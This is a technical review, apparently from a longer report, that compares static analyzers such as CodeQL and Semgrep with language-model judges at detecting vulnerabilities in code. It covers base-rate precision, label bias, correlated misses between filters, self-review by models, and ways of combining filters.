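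Pellew and Raza also found that models had higher recall and precision than analyzers. On their 676 flaws in 26 Python applications, Semgrep had 17.5% recall and 20.5% precision, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 49.8% recall and 78.5% precision. For SQL injection alone, they report 95% recall for models and 32% for analyzers. Sonnet produced no usable result for three applications, whose flaws counted as missed, so its overall recall would probably have been higher if it had finished every scan.

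But these are public teaching applications with deliberate flaws, and Pellew and Raza acknowledge that models have probably seen some of them in training. People wrote all the code, so the results may not carry over to AI-written code.

### 800 labeled snippets

General-purpose models can look much worse on short snippets. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters on 400 vulnerable and 400 safe snippets to find a way to score code from a new prompting method. The snippets came from CyberNative, a dataset that pairs each coding question with one vulnerable and one safe answer.

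Two of the six filters were analyzers, CodeQL and Meta's rule-based Insecure Code Detector (ICD). Three were general-purpose models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and a Claude model listed only as "Sonnet". The sixth was Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned to label code as safe or unsafe, much like the small classifier that Thang and colleagues used.

Recall minus the false positive rate, r − f, is a convenient summary of such results. It is 0 for a filter that flags code at random and 1 for a perfect filter, and unlike precision, it doesn't depend on the base rate. The last column below uses the precision formula to estimate what share of alerts would be correct if 10% of the code were vulnerable instead of half.

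| | Vulnerable, flagged (of 400) | Safe, flagged (of 400) | r − f | Precision at a 10% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 150 | 148 | 0.005 | 10% |
| ICD | 278 | 191 | 0.22 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 352 | 247 | 0.26 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 365 | 305 | 0.15 | 12% |
| Sonnet | 359 | 268 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 388 | 24 | 0.91 | 64% |

For GPT-5.5, r is 365/400 = 0.9125 and f is 305/400 = 0.7625, so

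precision = 0.1 × 0.9125 / (0.1 × 0.9125 + 0.9 × 0.7625) = 0.12

Out of 1,000 programs, 100 of them vulnerable, GPT-5.5 would flag about 778 and catch 91 of the vulnerable ones. About one in nine flagged programs would have a real flaw, barely more than the one in ten among programs picked at random. CodeQL would flag 371 and catch about 38, no better than random picking. The fine-tuned judge would flag 151 and catch 97.

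Sonnet has a slightly higher r − f than ICD but a slightly lower precision. The reason is clear if the precision formula is rewritten with q, the share of all code that the filter flags:

precision − b = b·(1 − b)·(r − f) / q

The left side is how much an alert improves on the base rate. With r − f held fixed, this improvement is smaller for a filter that flags more code. Sonnet would flag 69% of the code and miss about 10 of the 100 vulnerable programs, while ICD would flag 50% and miss about 30.

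There are reasons to doubt all three conclusions that the table appears to support: that a team should ignore CodeQL, distrust GPT-5.5 and use a tiny fine-tuned model.

### Wrong labels or wrong verdicts

GPT-5.5's false positive rate would be too high if many of the "safe" answers were actually vulnerable. An answer that fixes the intended flaw can easily contain another one. Suppose a share h of the safe snippets are really vulnerable, and GPT-5.5 flags these as often as the other vulnerable snippets. Its true false positive rate would then be

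(0.7625 − 0.9125·h) / (1 − h)

If half of the safe labels were wrong, this figure would still be 61%. It would fall to 10% only if about 82% of them were wrong. That seems unlikely, though only a careful reading of the snippets could rule it out. The fine-tuned judge passed 376 of the 400 "safe" snippets, so its results would also look very different if that many labels were wrong.

The fine-tuned judge had the advantage of training on similar examples. It may have learned what CyberNative's safe answers usually look like, such as a particular replacement for a dangerous function, without learning to recognize flaws elsewhere. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) cites a similar case, in which a model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 of 68% on BigVul, a dataset of real flaws, but 3% on PrimeVul, a more carefully built one.

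Short snippets put CodeQL at a disadvantage. That can explain why it missed 250 vulnerable snippets, but not why it flagged 148 safe ones, since it usually reports nothing when the source of untrusted input is missing. The vulnerable and safe answers to a question probably share much of their code, and if a rule matches something in the shared part, CodeQL flags both. This would also explain why it flagged almost equal numbers of safe and vulnerable snippets. Counting the pairs in which each filter flagged only the vulnerable version would test this explanation, but Xu and colleagues report only totals.

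They did run a useful check on the fine-tuned judge. They labeled 142 Python programs written by models, of which 60 were vulnerable and 82 safe, and tested three of the filters again:

| | Vulnerable, flagged (of 60) | Safe, flagged (of 82) | r − f | Precision at a 10% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 20 | 41 | −0.17 | 7% |
| ICD | 41 | 37 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 47 | 10 | 0.66 | 42% |

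The judge's false positive rate rose from 6% to 12%, and its recall fell from 97% to 78%. Its result on the 800 snippets was therefore partly due to familiar data, but the judge kept most of its lead over the analyzers. If 10% of the samples were vulnerable, more than half of its alerts would be false.

This check has limits too. Xu and colleagues cross-checked their labels with other language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which may have favored flaws that models tend to notice. There are 142 programs, the same as the number of Python questions they held back from CyberNative for testing, so the programs probably answer the same kind of question as the judge's training data. They didn't test GPT-5.5, Sonnet or DeepSeek on these programs, so we can't directly compare the fine-tuned judge with a strong general model on assistant code.

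CodeQL's negative score means that a program it flagged was less likely than average to be vulnerable. With so few programs, the score could be partly due to chance. It also isn't typical of CodeQL, whose r − f was about 0.23 on the 1,080 GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari studied.

### The same model on different code

GPT-5.5 behaved very differently in Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*. They used 526 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, 266 of them vulnerable. The published rates give:

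| | Recall | False positive rate | r − f | Precision at a 10% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 8.5% | 0.37 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 17.3% | 0.37 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.1% | 28.5% | 0.43 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 60.0% | 0.35 | 15% |

GPT-5.5 flagged 76% of the safe snippets from CyberNative but only 17% of the safe functions here, so its false positive rate depends on more than the model itself. The two studies used different code and ran the models separately, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the code and how much from the prompt or settings.

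GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same r − f, although Gemini's recall is about twice as high as GPT-5.4's. They seem about equally good at distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones, but Gemini flags functions on much weaker evidence. At a 10% base rate, more than a third of the alerts a team got from GPT-5.4 would be correct, compared with about one in seven from Gemini.

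One case shows that a model can notice a missing check and still call the code safe. A function in QEMU, a program that emulates computers, reads an item from a list without checking that the position is within the list. GPT-5.4 called the function safe when asked for a verdict, but pointed out the missing check when asked only to describe how the function uses memory.

Trad and colleagues trained a separate classifier on such descriptions, and it reached 75.5% accuracy. But giving GPT-5.4 its own descriptions before asking for a verdict lowered its recall from 45.5% to 39.8% and did not reduce false alarms.

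They also trained a classifier on the code alone. It reached 67.9% accuracy, slightly below GPT-5.5's 68.1%, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen judge reached 95.5% on CyberNative. The training methods differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that CyberNative's pairs are easier to tell apart than functions from real projects, and that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a large lead.

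Semgrep flagged 1 of the 266 vulnerable functions and Cppcheck flagged 17, with one false alarm between them. Trad and colleagues put each function in its own file, so the analyzers couldn't use the code around it.

### How the labels favor one side

The source of the labels can determine the result of a comparison between filters. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examines 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from DevGPT, a collection of real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. The researchers ran several static analyzers on the snippets, read the code behind each warning, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities, all of them flagged by at least one analyzer. Of these, GPT-4.1 found 46, GPT-5 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 45.

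These results can't show that analyzers are better than models. The analyzers together found all 56 flaws by definition, because the researchers looked for flaws only where an analyzer had raised a warning. If a full reading of the snippets had turned up another 44 flaws, the analyzers' recall would have dropped from 100% to 56%. GPT-5's could have ended up anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on how many of the new flaws it found.

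The manual reading removed the analyzers' false alarms from the labels but couldn't add the flaws they had missed. The study is still useful for measuring progress between models, since all of them were tested on flaws chosen the same way. The researchers report that detection and repair rates rose from about 50% with GPT-4o in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% with the three newer models in September 2025.

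Labels based on published fixes probably favor models over analyzers. Many large projects already run analyzers and fix what they report, often before anyone publishes a vulnerability, so the published flaws are disproportionately ones that analyzers miss. Models may also have seen the published fixes during training. Both effects could have widened the gap in the study by Li and colleagues, although neither seems likely to account for all of it.

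If the reference list of flaws is incomplete, an analyzer or a judge can be marked wrong for reporting a real flaw that the list omits. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that the open models it tested raised many false alarms, but also reported some promising findings that it couldn't verify because its reference list didn't include them.

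The safest labels come from people who read every sample without knowing what any filter reported. This is slow, and the labels still depend on what the readers notice. Even with such labels, results on short snippets may not predict results on a whole project. In the two studies of whole applications, the best models beat CodeQL or Semgrep on both recall and precision. On snippets and single functions, the best models had higher recall, but analyzers were often at least as precise.

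The table shows the main results. Precision is comparable only within a test set, because test sets differ in their share of vulnerable code and their rules for counting a false alarm.

| Test set | Filter | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues: Java projects | Horusec | 38% | not calculated |
| | Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 100% | not calculated |
| Gnieciak and Szandala: 63 flaws in small C# projects | CodeQL | 33% | 81% |
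| | Snyk Code | 67% | 74% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 87% | 74% |
| Li and colleagues: 265 flaws in large projects | CodeQL | 14% | 3% |
| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | 62% | 46% |
| | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 72% | 31% |
| Pellew and Raza: 676 flaws in Python applications | Semgrep | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% |
| Xu and colleagues: 800 snippets, 50% vulnerable | CodeQL | 38% | 50% |
| | ICD | 70% | 59% |
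| | GPT-5.5 | 91% | 54% |
| | Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 97% | 94% |
| Xu and colleagues: 142 Python programs written by models, 42% vulnerable | CodeQL | 33% | 33% |
| | ICD | 68% | 53% |
| | Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 78% | 82% |
| Trad and colleagues: 526 C and C++ functions, 51% vulnerable | Cppcheck | 6% | 94% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 54% | 76% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 62% |

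## Do judges miss the mistakes that models make?

A team that has one model write code and another review it is relying on the two having different weaknesses. A model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write, which would make *self-review*, where a model judges its own code, a poor check. Different models may also write and overlook the same kinds of flaws, in which case *cross-model review*, where a different model judges the code, wouldn't add much either. Analyzers may also miss the same flaws as each other, so that running a second one catches little more. These would all be *shared blind spots*, but each needs separate evidence. For example, a model could be as good at reviewing its own code as anyone else's and still miss the same flaws as every other judge.

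### How much two filters miss together

Suppose one filter misses a share m₁ of the flaws and another misses m₂. If their misses are independent, both will miss m₁ × m₂ of the flaws. Comparing this with the share that both really miss gives a measure of dependence:

dependence = (share missed by both) / (m₁ × m₂)

A value of 1 means that one filter's misses reveal nothing about the other's. Above 1, the filters tend to miss the same flaws.

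The 1,080 GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labeled allow this calculation for analyzers. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs, Semgrep flagged 54%, and 30% drew a flag from both. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| Share of vulnerable programs | Semgrep flagged | Semgrep missed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL flagged | 30% | 4% | 34% |
| CodeQL missed | 24% | 42% | 66% |
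| Total | 54% | 46% | 100% |

Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and the other analyzer missed 66%. If their misses were independent, about 30% of the programs (0.66 × 0.46) would have escaped both. In fact 42% did, so the dependence, the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted one, is about 1.4. This is close to the worst possible overlap, since the share missed by both can't exceed the 46% that Semgrep missed.

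A team that already ran Semgrep would gain little from CodeQL. If the two tools' misses were independent, CodeQL would have caught 34% of the vulnerable programs that Semgrep missed, or about 16% of all the vulnerable programs. It actually caught 4%, or about 17 programs.

The dependence ratio is only meaningful alongside the miss rates, because they limit how high it can go. If two filters each miss half the flaws, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if they miss exactly the same ones. If each misses a tenth, the limit is 10.

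Filters can be dependent without one having copied the other, because some flaws are hard for both. Imagine that half of all flaws are of kinds that two analyzers have rules for, and each analyzer independently misses 20% of these. Neither has a rule for the other half, so both miss all of it. Each analyzer then misses 60% overall, and independence predicts that both miss 36%. But the real figure is

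0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × 1 = 52%

In general, the share of flaws that both filters miss is the product of their average miss rates, m₁ × m₂, plus the covariance of those rates across kinds of flaw. The share is larger when both filters tend to miss the same kinds of flaw.

Missing authorization, the flaw in the shop's `show_order` page, may well belong to the half without rules. In a study of 3,700 programs described below, a model judge reported 536 cases of it, and none of the four analyzers flagged any. Different judges can also struggle with the same kinds of flaw, such as leaks of fields that nothing in the code marks as private.

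### Similar flaws from different models

Two studies from July 2026 found that different models often write insecure code in response to the same requests. Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing*, gave 148 requests from LLMSecEval to five open models with at most 30 billion parameters. Each model answered each request five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every program for nine kinds of flaw and reported at least one in 69% of the programs.

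All five models produced a flawed program at least once on 94 of the requests (63.5%), and there were only three requests on which no model did. Together, these 97 requests make up the 65.5% on which the paper says all five models agreed.

Some agreement would occur by chance because flaws were so common. The published figures imply that the least flawed model produced at least one flaw on 80% of requests, another on 85%, and the most flawed on 90%. If the models had failed independently, all five would have failed on between 40% and 50% of requests. They all failed on 63.5%, which suggests that some requests tend to produce flaws in almost any model's code.

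Agreement between models in Peng and colleagues' study doesn't show that the models wrote the same flaw. One model might hard-code a password where another leaves out a length check, and the study would count this as agreement. The labels also come from a judge, and Peng and colleagues reviewed only 36 of its judgments by hand, in a pilot.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compared specific flaws, but in just nine scripts. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each wrote a script to collect product data from web pages, one to send emails and one to sort files. Claude Code reviewed the scripts and later merged its 45 findings into 17 classes. Nine classes appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two.

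Part of this overlap may come from the reviewer. The prompt asked Claude Code for at most five problems per script, and it found exactly five in each. If it tends to mention the same five problems for every email script, three email scripts will look alike. Some of the risks also came from the features requested. Any script that fetches a web address supplied by its user needs to check that address, and Kahn and Hastings didn't ask for a check.

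In February, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) reported that each model also has its own recurring flaws. They used CodeQL and Semgrep to scan web applications built by six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. For each model, they compiled a profile of recurring flaws from some of its applications, then measured what share of the scanners' findings in its other applications matched the profile.

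Using another model's profile instead lowered coverage under Semgrep by 16.4 percentage points, a factor of 1.36, which implies a fall from about 62% to 46%. Random lists of the same length contained at least one correct finding in only 20% of applications, so their average coverage was at most 20%, much lower than with the wrong model's profile. By this measure, models share a large part of their mistakes, and a smaller part is specific to each model.

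CodeQL or Semgrep can detect all of these flaws. A manual check put the scanners' precision at 82% and 74%, but it couldn't reveal flaws that both had missed. Like the July studies, this one measured what models write, not whether judges then overlook the flaws.

### Why judges might share them

Different models learn from much of the same public code. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models leave out checks on memory sizes because most C code on the internet leaves them out too. A judge trained on that code might treat the omission as normal. Similarly, a model that had learned to put quotation marks around SQL placeholders would do so in `find_orders` and might accept them as a judge.

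The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the paper compared 349 models and found that pairs agreed on 42% of their joint errors, against 13% by chance.

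Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Picking the two most accurate models therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared mistakes affect judging, by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. When a weaker model made the same mistake as the judge, its answer was marked correct, so judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. The overestimate was larger for models from the judge's own company or family.

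The finding that models agree 60 percent of the time when both are wrong doesn't transfer directly to vulnerability detection. Security judges often answer only yes or no, in which case two judges that are both wrong about a program always agree. A more useful measure would be the share of flaws that both judges miss, divided by the product of their miss rates. This ratio would be 1 if their misses were independent. The multiple-choice results are a reason to expect it to be above 1, but they can't be used to estimate how far above.

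### Models reviewing their own code

Testing whether a model is unusually bad at reviewing its own code requires at least two models, each reviewing both its own code and the other's. If a model reviews only its own code, it might miss vulnerabilities because the code is hard for any judge, or because the model is a poor judge of anyone's code.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now far out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models each completed 121 Python tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged all 484 programs and tried to repair the vulnerable ones. The study counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or the human reviewers flagged it, and 76% of the programs met this definition.

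| | GPT-3.5's code | GPT-4's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5: correct verdicts | 58 of 121 | 52 of 121 |
| GPT-4: correct verdicts | 91 of 121 | 90 of 121 |
| GPT-3.5: repaired at first attempt | 28 of 92 | 30 of 91 |
| GPT-4: repaired at first attempt | 56 of 92 | 50 of 91 |

The two models gave 58 + 90 = 148 correct verdicts out of 242 on their own code and 52 + 91 = 143 on each other's. Each total includes both models once as judge and once as author, so differences in judging ability and code difficulty largely cancel out. The remaining advantage for self-review is small and well within what chance could produce.

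By contrast, the models repaired fewer flaws in their own code (78 of 183, or 43%) than in each other's (86 of 183, or 47%). Both also did worse on their own code than on code from either of the open models. Gong and colleagues call this a "blind spot" in self-repair. But if each model's success rates on code from the four models were ordered at random, both would still do worst on their own code one time in 16.

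The repair prompt named the flaw, so a failed repair doesn't show that the model had overlooked it. The pattern also changed on tasks that CodeQL covers when CodeQL and Bandit reported the remaining problems over five rounds. GPT-4 then fixed 85.5% of the flaws in its own code and 77.4% of those in GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 was still slightly worse at fixing its own code than GPT-4's.

The larger problem in 2024 was that these models judged code poorly, whoever wrote it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, while always answering "vulnerable" would have been right 76% of the time. The paper's counts suggest that the main cause was missed vulnerabilities, although the paper mainly blames false alarms. At most 15 of GPT-4's 123 wrong verdicts were false alarms, so it missed at least 108 of the 369 vulnerable programs, or 29%. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 missed at least 68%.

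Blain and Noiseux tested self-review on flaws for which COBALT's solver had found triggering values. They gave each program back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70 of 89 programs:

| Author and judge | Own programs flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
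| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't recognize the flaws they write. It also suggests that judges and analyzers miss different flaws, since CodeQL had flagged none of these programs.

But the experiment included no safe programs. A judge that calls every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, and the results don't rule this out for Mistral Large. The concern is realistic because GPT-5.5 flagged 76% of the safe snippets in the test by Xu and colleagues. A judge that flagged programs at that rate, whether or not they were vulnerable, would flag about 70 of any 89.

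No model reviewed another's code either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 13 of its own 19 programs, but whether that suggests a weakness or an advantage in reviewing its own code depends on whether another model, such as GPT-4o, would have flagged 18 of them or only 8. Without that comparison, the result shows at most that a model can catch some of its own mistakes.

The paper describes a gap between how often models detect their own flaws (78.7%) and how often they produce flaws (55.8%). These figures come from different sets of programs and partly different models. Subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning, since a model could write flaws in every program and detect all of them on review. The relevant comparison is between how a model writes code and how it judges the same code when asked about security.

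### Asking for secure code

If models can recognize flaws but don't apply that ability when writing code, mentioning security in the original request should help. Published results range from almost no effect to a very large one.

Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The number of vulnerable programs fell from 162 to 152 out of 250 (64.8% to 60.8%). Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse.

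Xu and colleagues added a request for secure code to tasks from CyberNative. Averaged over six commercial models that they accessed in August 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of answers rated safe rose from 21.8% to 84.3%. Their other tests, with open models, gave much smaller gains:

| Test | Models | Scored by | Secure without instruction | Secure with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
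| Blain and Noiseux, 50 prompts | Five, including GPT-4o | COBALT | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| CyberNative | Six commercial models | Fine-tuned judge | 21.8% | 84.3% |
| CyberNative | Four open models, 4 to 14 billion parameters | Fine-tuned judge | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| CWEval | Six open models | Security tests | 54.3% | 66.4% |
| BaxBench | Gemma 4 31B | Attacks | 39.3% | 44.8% |

(The CWEval figures are the share of tasks on which at least one of ten answers passed the security tests. The 17.8% comes from first drafts in a separate experiment on the same tasks.)

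Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Some CyberNative requests explicitly call for unsafe code. One is to copy a string into a ten-character buffer with `strcpy`, which doesn't check whether the string fits. A model that follows that instruction writes a vulnerability. A request for secure code then gives the model a reason to depart from the instruction, and the fix is well known. The model may already have been able to recognize the danger without that request.

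Blain and Noiseux's prompts usually don't specify a method. In the one about reading integers from a file, the danger is an unchecked multiplication that the prompt never mentions. The instruction made essentially no difference to these memory flaws, but code handling passwords and cryptography improved slightly.

Stronger models also seem to respond better. On CyberNative, with the same judge, the small open models gained about 16 percentage points and the commercial ones more than 60. On CWEval, the share of tasks with a working, secure answer rose from 60.5% to 79.0% for Gemma 4 31B but stayed at 30.3% for Gemma 3 4B. Blain and Noiseux's five models are older than the commercial ones, so current models may gain more than the four points those five did.

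Scoring may account for some of the gap too. The fine-tuned judge was right about 84% of the 142 programs that people had labeled, and random mistakes at that rate couldn't produce a 62-point gain. But the judge was trained on CyberNative's safe answers. If a request for security makes models write in the style of those answers, the judge could rate their code as safe whether or not the flaw was gone. COBALT might make the opposite error and still flag a fixed program because it didn't recognize the added check. Tests that run the code avoid both problems, and they showed gains of 12 and 5.5 points, though only for open models.

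Peng and colleagues offer very weak evidence for their conclusion that asking for secure code has no effect. They found that words such as "secure" and "validate" in a request were uncorrelated with the number of flaws, but hardly any of their requests contained such words. None of the 51 riskiest did, and only one of the 29 safest did. They also didn't compare the same request with and without the words.

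A specific warning works better than a general one. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B predict which weaknesses might arise in each task, then added the predicted CWE entries to the prompt for the four small models. The share of safe answers rose to 91.2%, compared with 44.2% when the entries were chosen at random. With only the names and numbers of three weaknesses, and no descriptions, the share was still 88%. So the small models could often write safe code when told which weaknesses to avoid.

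When the same small models instead had to find the problems in their own drafts and rewrite them, only 54.9% of the results were safe. Outside advice had better results than self-review, but the adviser, Gemma 4 31B, was at least twice as large as any of the models it advised, and it gave its warnings before they wrote anything. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement came from using a different model or a better one.

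### Adding a second reviewer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran into the same difficulty in October. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. The 150 errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions, and most were not security flaws.

Claude then reviewed the files in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced them. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them too. A program compared each finding with the list of planted errors. In the first round of reviews, which has the most detailed results, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Pairs of reviews did better:

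| Reviews | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two Claude reviews, and the difference is statistically significant. The second Claude review found 8 errors that the first had missed, while the GPT-5.4 review found 29.

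This could be because different models miss different errors, or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer of these files. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds, so the second review in the Claude pair was weak.

This advantage is smaller when the mixed pair is compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews. One GPT-5.4 session failed, leaving 145 errors for the comparison. The mixed pair found 82 of them (56.6%) and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 (52.4%). The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the result is compatible with either no benefit from mixing or a useful one.

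The two models' misses weren't independent either. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 36%. They both missed 65 errors, or 43%, which is 1.2 times the expected rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two of those 65.

A second reviewer's value depends on the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that it catches. That share can be high because the second reviewer has different strengths or because it is good at everything, so the effects of diversity and ability are hard to separate. Choosing two models of equal overall ability doesn't fully solve the problem, because one may be better at code and the other at documents.

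On the ten code files, Claude judged its own work at least as well as GPT-5.4 did. Averaged over all sessions, Claude's recall was 36.7% and its precision was 46.9%. GPT-5.4, which also received the original request, had a recall of 40.0% and a precision of 35.6%. These results give no sign that Claude is especially blind to its own mistakes, but ten files are too few to establish much.

Planted errors are also a poor test of whether a model misses its own mistakes. Claude inserted them on request, so it could recognize them well enough to create them. A model may have much more trouble finding flaws that it introduces while trying to do the job properly.

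The result is also uncertain because Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output, and because the matching program could credit a finding for pointing to the right line even if it described the wrong problem. Many of Claude's first-round reviews were in English, while the list of errors was in Korean, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found. When Song repeated the comparison on older public data from another benchmark, mixing models raised recall by only 0.5 percentage points over two reviews by the same model, which is well within chance.

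Starting a new session made little difference in this study. Claude's average F1 was 28.6% in new sessions and 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. Asking for a second review in that conversation lowered F1 to 21.7%, mostly because Claude raised more false alarms and found fewer errors.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would take several models of similar strength and have every model judge code from every other model as well as its own. Let m(A, B) be the share of flaws in A's code that B misses. For two models, the self-review penalty is then

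½ [m(A, A) + m(B, B)] − ½ [m(A, B) + m(B, A)]

This is the same comparison made above with Gong and colleagues' counts, but it uses missed flaws instead of all verdicts. The result is positive if models are worse at finding flaws in their own code than their general ability and the difficulty of the code would predict. With more than two models, the researchers could average the result over all pairs.

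The flaws should be ones the models wrote by themselves in response to ordinary requests. Each judge would receive the code without its author's name and get credit only for identifying the right flaw.

The test also needs safe programs from every author, preferably answers to the same requests, to distinguish a blind spot from a general tendency to flag unfamiliar code. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the vulnerable programs and 40% of the safe ones written by another model, but 80% and 30% of those it wrote itself. The difference between the two rates, r − f, is 0.5 in both cases, so the judge is more suspicious of the other model's code but no better at telling which of it is vulnerable.

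The labels should come from running the code, because a model that labels the programs may miss the same vulnerabilities as the judges. For `show_order`, the test would log in as dana, check that she can open order 5012, and then request order 5013. If the page shows that order, which belongs to another customer, the program is vulnerable regardless of what any model or analyzer reports. CWEval and BaxBench already work this way. Programs that pass these tests would still need human review before serving as safe controls.

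The researchers could also use the same data to find which judges tend to miss the same flaws. For each pair, they could divide the share of flaws that both miss by the product of their miss rates, then compare this ratio with the one for two separate runs of the same judge. If a mixed pair misses fewer flaws than two runs of either member, combining different judges is useful in itself. Beating two runs of the weaker member would not be enough, because the stronger judge's ability could explain the improvement.

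A study of two models would need roughly 660 vulnerable programs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a self-review penalty of five percentage points, assuming a miss rate of about 30% and independent verdicts. Gong and colleagues had about 90 from each.

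## Combining the two and sending findings back to the assistant

A team that runs both an analyzer and a judge has to decide what to do when only one of them flags the code, whether the judge should see the analyzer's alerts, and whether a finding goes to a person or back to the assistant. These choices affect how many flaws get through and how much good code the filters flag or damage.

### Either filter or both

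Suppose filters A and B have recalls r_A and r_B, and a share r_AB of the vulnerable samples draws a flag from both. If the team acts when either filter objects, its recall is

r_A + r_B − r_AB

If the combined filter acts only when both the analyzer and the judge flag the code, its recall is r_AB, the fraction of vulnerable samples that both flag. False positive rates combine the same way, but over safe samples. Compared with a single filter, acting when either tool flags the code can raise recall and the false positive rate but can't lower them, while requiring both to flag it has the opposite effect.

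On the 1,080 GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labeled, flagging a program when either CodeQL or Semgrep flags it would catch 58% of the vulnerable programs, and requiring both to flag it would catch 30%. CodeQL's false positive rate was 11% and Semgrep's was 32%, so the "either" rule would flag between 32% and 43% of the safe programs, and the "both" rule at most 11%. If 5% of the programs were vulnerable, precision would be 7% to 9% under the "either" rule and at least 13% under the "both" rule.

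Pooling works badly when the filters share false alarms and one of them already catches nearly everything. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four free analyzers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,325 of them safe. CodeQL alone caught 97.0% of the vulnerable programs and flagged 68.2% of the safe ones. Adding the other three could raise recall by at most three points, but it raised the false positive rate to 98.3%.

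Requiring the analyzers to agree didn't help much either. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube agreed in flagging at least 710 of the safe programs, or 54%. One of these programs stores a user's text under one key of a lookup table and a fixed text under another, then uses only the fixed text in a shell command. CodeQL and Semgrep flag it because they don't track which key each value came from.

An analyzer and a judge work differently, so they may share fewer errors. Yarema, Zagorodna and colleagues, in *Research on a hybrid approach to detecting software code vulnerabilities using LLM*, tested this on ten C# snippets containing 32 flaws. Microsoft's Roslyn Analyzers and the model DeepSeek V3 each found 27. Based on the counts for each snippet, a filter that accepted findings from either tool would have found 29 to 32 flaws and raised five to eight false alarms.

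The researchers instead gave DeepSeek the analyzer's report and let it reject alerts or add its own findings. This version found 30 flaws and raised only two false alarms, but in one snippet it missed a flaw that the analyzer had caught. Ten snippets are also too few to show that the method works in general.

### A judge that sorts alerts

In a more common design, the judge only decides which of the analyzer's alerts are real. *QASecClaw* uses Semgrep and a model this way. Suppose the analyzer has recall r and false positive rate f, and the judge keeps a share k of the true alerts and dismisses a share d of the false ones. Together they have

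recall = r·k

false positive rate = f·(1 − d)

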